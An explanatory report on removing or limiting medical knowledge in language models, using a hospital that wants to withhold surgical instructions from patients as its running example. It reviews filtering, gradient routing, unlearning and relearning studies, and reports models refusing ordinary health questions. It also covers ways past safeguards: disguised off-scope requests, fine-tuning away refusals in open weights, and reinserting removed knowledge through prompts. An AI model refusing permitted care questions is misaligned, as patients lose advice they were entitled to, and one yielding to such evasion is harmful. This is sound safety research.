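| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering damaged both medicine and biology more than document filtering did, but in about the same proportion, with roughly three units of medical loss for each unit of biology loss. Adding gradient ascent to document filtering improved the ratio to about seven to one. It also made recovery 20 times slower, increasing the text required from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to two million. But even two million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's training data.

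These counts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, partly because the studies measured relearning differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical papers well, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts for an exam. The difference may matter little to the hospital, since few patients would extract a model from an app and retrain it.

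Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed by giving theirs a passage that contained the answer. A patient could therefore paste in a page from a surgical manual. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can also be useful, because a provider could connect the same filtered model to a specialist library for trusted users and withhold the library from everyone else. A hospital could give surgeons access to the library but not patients.

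### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

Critics of filtering argue that a model has to understand a subject to handle it properly. If the hospital's model has never read about surgery, it may not recognise a request for surgical instructions, and it may answer with nonsense instead of declining. These critics think the developer should teach the model everything and then train it to refuse such requests. Earlier work on offensive language gives them some support, because models that had read less toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well.

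Rathi and Radford tested the objection with their largest models. They trained each one to refuse consumer health questions and answer general requests normally, then tested it on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as medical ones.

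Their explanation is that the model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it was not. That is easier than recognising toxicity, because offensive text is made of ordinary words that also appear elsewhere in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise a related distinction. They suggest that removing examples of a tendency such as rudeness from the training data does little to prevent it, because the tendency does not depend on precise knowledge. Facts about a virus, in their view, come from a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot produce the facts.

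A model does not need medical knowledge to refuse medical questions. The hospital's model has a harder task because it must refuse to give the steps of a tumour resection but still answer a question about morning headaches.

### Telling one specialty from another

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a filtered model can tell parts of medicine apart. They trained a simple classifier to sort neurology papers from infectious disease papers using only the model's internal states. Filtered and unfiltered models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text, but token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered models at separating the two subjects from each other. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

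A developer who filtered out all of medicine therefore could not easily train the model to refuse questions on one specialty and respond differently to another. But the models tested had 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the study. In the test of medicine against everything else, token-filtered models also lagged at small sizes and caught up at larger ones, so the gap between specialties might close too.

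The experiment also removed both subjects, whereas the hospital would filter out surgery and keep neurology. The hospital's model would be trained on the vocabulary of neurology but not that of surgery, and filtered models handled that kind of boundary well. How well this works would depend on how distinct surgery's vocabulary is. "Craniotomy" would be unfamiliar to such a model, but "artery", "swelling" and "dura" would not. A patient could ask how to open and drain a swelling without using any unfamiliar words.

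The same difficulty would arise earlier, when the filter had to decide which tokens were surgical. Consider the sentence "The tumour was pressing on the optic nerve, so the surgeon approached it from above." The first half teaches diagnosis, and the second half, which teaches surgery, makes little sense without it. Labelling mistakes matter because even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their medical labels.

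They found that a developer can compensate by making the filter stricter, so that it removes nearly all the unwanted text along with a good deal of wanted text. A large enough model learns the wanted subject from what remains. In their experiments, the lost text came mostly from the border between medicine and biology. If the target were surgery, it would come from emergency medicine, anaesthesia and the diagnosis of tumours, which a system for patients most needs. That loss would also be much harder to make up, because many accounts of brain tumours mention an operation, whereas a model can learn biology from an enormous number of pages that never mention a patient.

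Labels might be easier to get, because token classifiers trained only on labels for whole sentences or documents performed almost as well as those trained on a label for each token. A developer could therefore start from existing categories, such as the subject headings of medical journals.

Even a perfect filter can weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English Wikipedia without the articles labelled as biology. It was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on the full set. This loss would matter to a patient who needed the missing knowledge. A comparison with a model retrained without biology would not show it, however, because the filtered model is that retrained model.

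The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Evidence from filtering out medicine as a whole therefore gives only limited support for filtering out one specialty, and less for filtering out the steps of an operation while keeping knowledge of aftercare.

### Confining a domain to removable parameters

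Gradient routing trains a model on all the data but controls which parts of the model each text changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, added spare neurons to some layers of a small model, trained it so that text on the unwanted subject mainly changed those neurons, and then deleted them. A very short round of ordinary training repaired the damage from the deletion.

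They also found that routed parameters pick up related material, an effect they call absorption. In a model with 303 million parameters, they directed all learning about the word "California" into a single number in the internal state of certain layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Absorption makes the method tolerant of missing labels, because the same parameters tend to learn from unlabelled text on the subject. It could also be a drawback for the hospital, because parameters set aside for tumour surgery might absorb some knowledge of tumour diagnosis, which would then be deleted with them.

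Shilov and colleagues refined the method and applied it to biology in Wikipedia. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens matter, and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. They switched these parameters off for a tenth of the remaining articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The model trained normally on the other articles, which may have contained some unlabelled biology.

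After deletion, the model was worse at biology than two filtered models with the same skill in neighbouring subjects. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model needed 92 million tokens of further biology training to match an unfiltered model, as many as the model with the broader filter needed and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. Its general performance fell by about as much as it would have with 5% less training compute.

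The advantage over filtering is clearest when labels are missing. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove a model's Spanish while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The resulting model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same fifth would have let the model learn from all 144 million. This matters for the hospital because surgical passages are hard to find in web text.

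In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each its own module, a small set of extra parameters that the developer can switch on or off. They measured the knowledge that remained after removal as the share of normal training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, so a lower score means more thorough removal. When every document was labelled, switching modules off came close to filtering the training data, in models of up to five billion parameters. When half the labels were missing, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering.

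Roland and colleagues got five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five separate runs. A hospital group could turn such a model's surgical module on for surgeons and off in its patient app. The researchers caution that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. They also measured only how well the models predict text, and they do not know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

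### What a hospital can do with an existing model

All the filtering results above come from models whose developers controlled the training text from the start. A hospital usually adapts a general model that has already learned about surgery, so filtering the hospital's own files would come too late. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, and a hospital would begin only after the general model's training had finished.

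Most hospitals cannot train a model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 550 billion tokens without trying to match the best models of the same size, and the filtering alone took a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. A general developer would have to do the work instead, but would have little reason to produce a version without surgical knowledge for a few customers. Modules would lower the cost by letting one training run serve many customers, but the developer would still have to choose the subjects before training.

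*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a possible way around this for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. The method assigns the unwanted subject to some of the experts, and text on that subject can update only those experts and the routers. On general text, the method blocks the chosen experts, so the others learn to work without them. According to the paper, the unwanted knowledge in the original experts should fade because nothing in training reinforces it.

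This method could work on a model that a hospital already has, if it is a mixture-of-experts model. But the method freezes the parameters that all the experts share, including the attention and embedding parameters, so deleting the chosen experts would leave any surgical knowledge stored in those parameters intact.

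## The case for keeping the knowledge and limiting its use

A hospital that adopts an existing model can keep the model's surgical knowledge and limit how the system uses it. In the brain tumour case, the hospital would try to stop the system from telling patients how to operate, and the model would keep all its knowledge of tumours, operations and recovery. This avoids a forgetting update that could damage the model's knowledge of related subjects, and it lets surgeons use the same model.

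### Four ways to limit a system

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) describes safe completion, a newer form of this training from OpenAI. The model answers harmless requests directly and gives only general guidance when the details could help or harm. It refuses clearly harmful requests but points the user to something useful. If a patient asked how to drain an abscess at home, the model would leave out how to make the cut, explain which signs mean the infection is spreading, and say where to get treatment.

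The operator can also set the system's scope in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation. A clinic might instruct its assistant to book appointments, explain how to prepare for them, and pass questions about treatment to a nurse. The operator can change the scope by editing the prompt, without further training.

A classifier is a separate model that checks the user's question or the drafted answer and can block it. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes one that takes an answer, the patient's details and the rules to apply, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason. The rules cover medical errors and compliance, such as whether a system has diagnosed or prescribed beyond its authorised role. If missing information leaves a serious doubt, the classifier returns "unsafe". On the developers' own benchmark of 11 tests, the average F1 was 82.3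 out of 100 for the four-billion-parameter version and 87.4 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so even the larger one makes a fair number of mistakes.

A classifier that checks a model's answers needs medical knowledge. In one of the report's examples, an answer recommends a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 and cites US guidance that excludes levels above 190. The statin may well be right for the patient, but the cited guidance does not support it, and a classifier can catch this only if it can apply that guidance. Similarly, a hospital that removed surgical knowledge from every model it runs would have trouble recognising surgical answers in order to block them.

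The last kind of limit depends on who is asking. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free OpenAI product for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, separate from its consumer health product. A hospital could similarly give surgeons' accounts access to the steps of a resection and limit patients' accounts to symptoms and aftercare, whereas ordinary unlearning removes the knowledge for both groups.

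In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested role-based access to databases by having models write queries for users with different permissions. A separate step that checked each query against the access policy reduced the number of wrongly granted requests. Training the model on the permissions gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

### Removing information and preventing an output

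*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by A. Feder Cooper and many other computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, makes the main argument for this approach. It separates two goals that researchers both call unlearning. Removal takes away the influence of chosen training data on the parameters, suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the output, and achieving one does not achieve the other.

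If a developer deletes a phone number from the training data and retrains the model, the new model may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's own photographs of him.

A model retrained without surgical texts could still reconstruct part of an operation, and a model that never gives patients surgical instructions may still contain the full procedure. The hospital therefore has to decide whether to remove the knowledge or limit what the model outputs. Requests to delete records require removal, but keeping operating instructions from patients requires only control over outputs. Cooper and colleagues suspect that in many cases people care about suppression rather than removal.

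Cooper and colleagues do not think suppression is reliable, though. Filters make mistakes, and no technical method controls what people do with an answer. Advice on cleaning a wound is harmless, but someone could follow it after cutting open their own abscess. They also warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", and compare the idea to a computer that could run every program except the harmful ones. A toaster cannot help anyone build a weapon, but it can do little except make toast. Developers would face the same difficulty in building a model that can reason about all of medicine except surgery, whichever method they used.

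### How a forgotten subject returns through documents

Clinical systems increasingly work with text that was never in their training data. In September 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to patient records and public sources of clinical data, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agents that can operate other healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

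If the hospital removed surgical knowledge from its model but let the model open a patient's record, the record would contain the surgeon's account of the tumour resection. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "ununlearning". Once the removed knowledge is back in the prompt, the model can use it as if it had never been removed, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage in the prompt.

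Models also tend to accept the text they are given. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers gave models deliberately altered medical evidence, which often misled them. An automatic judge found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, and the researchers found its decisions reasonable in 100 cases they checked by hand.

The hospital could keep surgical documents away from the model, but the system needs them because whether clear fluid from a wound is an emergency depends partly on what the surgeon did. A classifier on the answer lets the model use these documents because it checks the text that would reach the patient, whether the steps came from the parameters, a search or a record. This is the best practical reason to prefer limits on behaviour, since it applies even if unlearning works perfectly.

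### Forgetting in the parameters and in memory

Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the system searches before it answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Unlearning* that a deleted fact can move between the model's parameters and this memory. The model may retrieve the fact from memory after unlearning, or reproduce it from the parameters and write it back into memory. They call this backflow and designed a procedure that deletes from both.

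The procedure starts with memory, where it adds the unwanted notes to a blocklist so that searches skip them. It then follows links from each note to the summaries and other items the system derived from it. It deletes items that depend only on unwanted notes and keeps those with support from other notes. The paper's formal definition is stricter and requires removing every derived item, including those that other notes also support.

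Training then changes the parameters by minimising

$$L = L_r + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is ordinary loss on the questions to keep. In the second, $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over next tokens on a question to forget, and $p_0$ is the distribution from an untrained model with random parameters. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, T flattens both, and λ sets the weight of forgetting. Unlike gradient ascent, this term has a natural stopping point, because it reaches zero once the model's predictions match the untrained model's.

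Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on II-Medical-8B, a medical model with eight billion parameters, and gave it a memory of 2,000 entries. The memory raised the model's average accuracy on three sets of medical questions from 77.7% to 87.8%. The table shows the results of making the model forget 100 questions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical board exams. The last column gives the result of a test that uses the model's loss to infer whether a question was in its training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

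| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Detecting training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Parameters only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Deletion from memory worked well when tested on its own. Accuracy from memory fell from 78% to 14% on the forgotten questions and rose from 54% to 56% on the others. But it added only 1.3 points of forgetting to what changing the parameters had already achieved. It had a larger effect on the test for training questions.

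After the procedure, the model still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, presumably because general medical knowledge is enough to answer most of them. A model retrained without those questions would probably score higher, at roughly 90%, because the original model did about as well on unseen questions as on these. By that standard, the procedure suppressed answers the model could have given without training on those questions.

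The paper's MedMCQA figures also contain an error somewhere, because two tables give identical results for the procedure, one labelled as forgetting 100 questions and the other 1,000.

None of these tests removed a specialty. To delete surgery from an assistant's memory, a hospital would have to go through the notes of nearly every patient who has had an operation, and the summaries built on those notes often mix the operation with other information about the patient.

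### How well assistants keep to their scope

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up language models as 21 assistants with narrow jobs, including a medical scheduler. Each system prompt described the job, the permitted and forbidden requests, and a standard reply for anything out of scope. The researchers asked questions within the scope, general exam questions outside it, and the same exam questions reworded to look in scope. In some tests, they added a reminder after the user's message telling the model to return to its instructions. The table gives the share of English questions that each model handled correctly.

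| Model | Accepted, within scope | Refused, plainly outside | Refused, outside but disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 with reminder | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reminder | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
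| Llama-3.3 with reminder | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |

The strongest models of 2025 stayed within their scope well. The reminder took Llama-3.3 from nearly useless to fairly good at screening requests, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than two-fifths of the requests it should have answered. A hospital therefore has to test its own combination of model and instructions.

Failures also tend to occur together. Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, normally refused 99.6% of plainly unrelated questions, but only 53.0% right after it had answered a disguised unrelated question.

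These tests are easier than the hospital's problem in one respect. A scheduler that declines a mathematics question only has to detect a change of subject. The hospital's system must explain the signs of a brain tumour but withhold the steps for removing one, and a user may ask about both in the same conversation.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues studied the opposite error, needless refusal. They had a language model rewrite harmful health requests into harmless ones that sounded similar, and kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven automatic moderators passed. On the hardest thousand, which at least ten of the 30 tested models had refused, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Selecting prompts this way partly explains the high rates. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, since up to three moderators may have objected to a prompt.

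Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, using 3,600 answers from each of four models. GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, 0.44%, mostly because of refusals in Swahili and Zulu. Needless refusal is therefore mainly a problem for questions close to restricted topics, including those the hospital's patients will ask about wounds and drugs.

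*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) comes closest to testing a clinical boundary, and it counts harm from missing advice as well as from bad advice. In one case, a patient with panic disorder has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five of its answers to the patient, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, though it described the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule every time.

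This shows that a model can withhold something from one kind of user and give it to another, which is what the hospital wants. Patients may be worse off as a result. Gringras listed the actions that a good answer should contain and marked those that safety training tends to discourage. In eight such pairs of cases, five models covered 82.0% of the marked actions for doctors and 68.9% for patients. They covered 72.9% of the other actions for doctors and 71.2% for patients.

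The size of this effect is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, the overall gap in what the models left out was smaller and came mostly from Llama 4's answers. With two other judges, the gaps could be zero. Gringras also chose cases in which caution and good care conflict, and no guideline supports the benchmark's own ten-day plan for the alprazolam patient.

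The evidence is mixed on whether a developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. In OR-Bench, an earlier general benchmark cited by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the models that refused more harmful requests also refused many more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.878. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which compared 21 models on four benchmarks, describes the two errors as largely independent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation between them among 72 models that gave commands to a care robot. On average, these models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. These results suggest that careful design can lower both errors at once.

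A developer may also choose different limits than a hospital would. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) observes that developers restrict diagnosis and treatment advice, for which they could be liable, but put no comparable limit on encouraging people to seek more care. An assistant could stay within such limits and still send many healthy people to a clinic. Tests of single questions can also miss harm from refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studied how users and professionals experience refusals in mental health conversations, argues that this harm depends on what comes before and after the refusal.

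### Pressure and public weights

The main objection to this approach is that the model still has the knowledge, so a user who tries hard enough may extract it. The results on disguised questions support this objection, especially for smaller models. A system prompt and a trained refusal both depend on how the model responds to the conversation, so one persuasive message may overcome both.

Checks outside the conversation are harder to defeat by persuasion. An account system can verify that a user is a surgeon, whereas a model can only go by what the user writes. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that models declined 15% of questions phrased as a patient's and only 5% of those phrased as a practitioner's. A classifier that reads only the drafted answer is not exposed to the user's arguments, though it can still make mistakes. The hospital can also log attempts to get around the limits, close an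 account and correct a weak rule the same day. If unlearning removed too much, restoring the lost knowledge would take longer.

A hospital can enforce a system prompt, a classifier or a login only while it controls the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and Cooper and colleagues note that such a model cannot enforce system-level limits on its own. The person who runs it decides whether to use them. Trained refusals remain in the parameters, but the new owner can weaken them with further training.

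Unlearning only partly answers this objection, because further training can bring the knowledge back, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. The hospital's model is also usually a copy of a public one, so if the hospital removed surgical knowledge from its copy of Qwen, anyone could still download Alibaba's original.

The objection is strongest for an app that runs entirely on a patient's phone. The hospital could include a small classifier, but could not see attempts to bypass it or be sure that the patient had installed the latest version. If the hospital kept the model on its own server instead, the app would need a connection to answer anything.

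## How far the loss spreads beyond the target

If a hospital does try removal, for example in an app it cannot control, the first drawback is whatever other knowledge the model loses. Researchers have measured this loss after removing hazardous biology, passages on ten encyclopaedia subjects, and the notes of up to 2,205 patients, but none of these targets was a medical specialty. Zhang and colleagues did remove knowledge of surgery and anxiety. They report accuracy by specialty but do not rank the specialties by how closely they relate to surgery.

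### Measuring loss against distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a test with questions at many distances from the removed subject. They compare the original model θ with the model after unlearning, θ′. If U(θ, c) is the share of questions on topic c that a model answers correctly, the loss on that topic is

$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

The ripple effect at distance x from a target t is the average loss over all topics at that distance:

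$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\Delta(c)\;\middle|\;d(t,c)=x\,\right]$$

If the original model answers 80% of the questions on rhinovirus correctly and the unlearned model answers 70%, the loss on that topic is 10 percentage points. Averaging the loss over all topics at the same distance from their targets gives one point on a curve of loss against distance. For a clean removal, the curve would start high at the target and fall quickly to zero.

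The test starts from the 1,273 questions on hazardous biology in the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for RMU. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. The program represents each article as a list of numbers and treats two articles as close if their lists are similar. Claude then extracted facts from each article and used them to write five four-option questions, which gave 352,961 different questions in total. The table shows an example ranking for the influenza B virus.

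| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10 to 50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50 to 100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100 to 250 | Virus-like particle |
| 250 to 500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Beyond 500 | Lists of films |

Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the ranking. When one article was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, the workers picked the nearer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance. The ranking therefore reliably separates near articles from distant ones, but its finer ordering is unreliable. It also mixes different meanings of a word, so the neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album and the colour orange.

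### What the curves look like

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The original model was about equally accurate at every distance from the target. Every method reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away.

How accuracy recovered with distance from the target depended on the method. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Losses were steep at every distance with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget text with ordinary training on retained text, and with TAR, which trains the model to resist later relearning. Circuit breaking and a method that projects unwanted directions out of the model's internal states left accuracy on distant topics close to the original.

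ELM's curve was nearly the same in four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and RMU's was nearly the same in Llama and Zephyr. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about a method by testing it on a small model first. Because the curves seem to depend more on the method than on the model, they cannot predict how far the damage spreads with the method used by Zhang and colleagues, which was not among the eight tested.

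How far the damage spreads also depends on when unlearning stops. Accuracy under RMU fell steadily as unlearning continued, while under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A developer who picks the version with the lowest score on the target may get one with wider damage.

Some loss near the target is intended. The nearest neighbour of "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which a developer would want the model to forget, but knowledge of the mumps virus, a neighbour of another target, would be worth keeping. The test does not separate wanted from unwanted losses, so the curves are better evidence of collateral loss at middle distances than close to the target.

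### The gap between test items and their neighbours

The models did much worse on the original hazardous biology questions than on questions about the most closely related topics, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. They conclude that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the concept behind them, and warn that testing only on the original questions can make it seem that a model has forgotten a subject when it has not.

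Part of the gap may arise simply because the original questions are specialist ones, while the neighbouring questions come from encyclopaedia articles and may test easier facts. The crowd workers found that difficulty did not change with distance, but they did not compare the generated questions with the original set. If the explanation is that the models had trained on the test questions themselves, it also fits RMU poorly, because RMU's forget text comes from biology papers.

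In the generated questions, the correct answer is option C 44.1% of the time and option D only 8.1% of the time. This flaw could distort the scores, because an unlearned model may fall back on one letter when it does not know the answer. It would score about 44% by always choosing C and 8% by always choosing D, even though its knowledge would be the same in both cases. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance does not affect the curves because both models see the same questions, but only one of them may be guessing this way.

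### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

Most of MMLU's 57 subjects have little to do with any one unlearning target. If unlearning lowered a model's score by 30 points on two subjects and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall by only about one point, roughly the drop that Li and colleagues found after RMU.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked directly for severe local damage in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They took keywords from the forget text, had a language model write harmless questions about them, and discarded any question that the forget text could answer. A language model then graded the written answers from 1 to 10. RMU had removed hazardous biology from Zephyr, and the other three methods had removed harmful advice, such as advice on weapons and drug abuse, from Mistral-7B.

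| Method | Answers on adjacent harmless questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 to 4.5 | 58.5% to 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a drift penalty | 7.3 to 2.3 | 53.5% to 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent with irrelevant answers as new targets | 7.3 to 3.5 | 53.5% to 51.2% |
| NPO with training on retained text | 7.3 to 3.7 | 53.5% to 53.6% |

After RMU, 45.7% of the answers to adjacent questions received the lowest possible grade. The model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Only 105 of 1,000 questions remained for RMU after filtering, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap from MMLU is too large for the small sample to explain. The question format also contributes to the gap, because picking one of four options is easier than writing an answer, and a multiple-choice score can stay high after the model's written answers have broken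 down.

Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned models failed. With RMU, the answers to 98.7% of the questions it found received the lowest grade. Failures therefore exist well away from the target, but the 98.7% figure does not measure how common they are, because the search kept only questions that had drawn the worst answers.

The failures on adjacent questions were hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues trained one unlearned model further on the questions it had failed, its average grade on adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases. When they used a drift penalty for the repair, harmful answers returned in 90% of cases. They then tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Over three rounds the grade went to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and they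 found new failures each time they searched again. A hospital that patched its model after each complaint could also keep finding new failures.

Test designers often make the problem worse by choosing retain questions that have little to do with the target. *BLUR* (2025) shows that unlearning methods that look highly effective on such benchmarks fail when a query combines a question to forget with one to retain.

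### Damage across ten ordinary subjects

The studies so far removed dangerous knowledge, which may be unusual. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) removed ordinary encyclopaedia knowledge instead. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by subject and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They unlearned each set starting from the original model, then tested the resulting model on the target passages, other passages from the same cluster, and the other nine clusters.

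The main measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The table shows the averages for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns come from a multiple-choice test on the content of the passages.

| Text tested | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
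|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target passages | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

If the original model typically gave the right token a probability of 0.5, these multiples would bring it down to about 0.10 on the target, 0.13 on the same subject and 0.21 elsewhere. Accuracy fell in the same order but much less, so perplexity makes the loss of usable knowledge look larger than it was. (The models in the accuracy test had slightly smaller rises in perplexity, of 4.97, 3.49 and 2.31 times.)

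Whether loss on the rest of the subject counts as damage depends on the request. It is collateral damage to someone who wants 50 particular passages forgotten, but a hospital trying to remove all of surgery would welcome it, because a forget set can only be a sample of the subject. The accuracy figures are discouraging for the hospital's goal. The model lost only 0.7 points more on the rest of the subject than on unrelated subjects, so gradient ascent on a sample hardly singled out the subject. The model also still answered more than half of the questions about the target correctly.

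Gradient ascent without any retained text, the crudest method, raised perplexity on the target by a factor of 12.85 on Qwen2.5-7B. NPO and a third method, UNDIAL, raised it by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65 on the two models, so they did far less damage but also removed much less. On average, the target was damaged most and other subjects least for every combination of model and method. Su and colleagues add that the damage varied between forget sets by a factor of 2.15. But they give the same figure for the ratio between the target and the other subjects, where it is correct (5.20 divided by 2.42), so the figure for forget sets may be a mistake.

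### Predicting the damage before removing anything

A developer would like to know which subjects are at risk before spending money on removal. Su and colleagues tried to predict this from the texts alone. They define the damage ratio as

$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

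where PPL is perplexity, e is the text they test and f is the forget set. A ratio of zero means the removal left e alone, and a ratio of 1 means it harmed e as much as the target. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama work out at roughly 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for the others.

The prediction works in four steps:

1. Turn every passage in the forget set and in the test text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
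2. Calculate 80 features of the pair, such as the length and variety of each text and the distance between their average lists.
3. Fit a standard statistical model that predicts the damage ratio from these features, using removals that have already taken place.
4. Apply it to a new pair of texts before any removal.

Su and colleagues fitted the predictor on some subjects and tested it on a subject it had not seen. The best version explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and method. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average positions of the two texts, and damage was lower when they were further apart. Forget sets whose passages closely resembled one another caused wider damage.

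Su and colleagues recommend using the predictor to rank risks rather than estimate exact losses, but they report conflicting figures for how well it ranks them. For UNDIAL, they give a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 on both models in one place, and 0.59 on Llama in another. Even the lower correlation would be useful for deciding where to check for damage first.

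A hospital could use the same approach to find which medical subjects lie closest to its surgical forget set and add more retained questions on those subjects. The predictor would be hard to fit, though. Su and colleagues used results from 90 removals for each combination of model and method, and their ten subjects were well separated by design. Specialties that share drugs, organs and symptoms lie much closer together, so a predictor fitted on encyclopaedia subjects would have to extrapolate.

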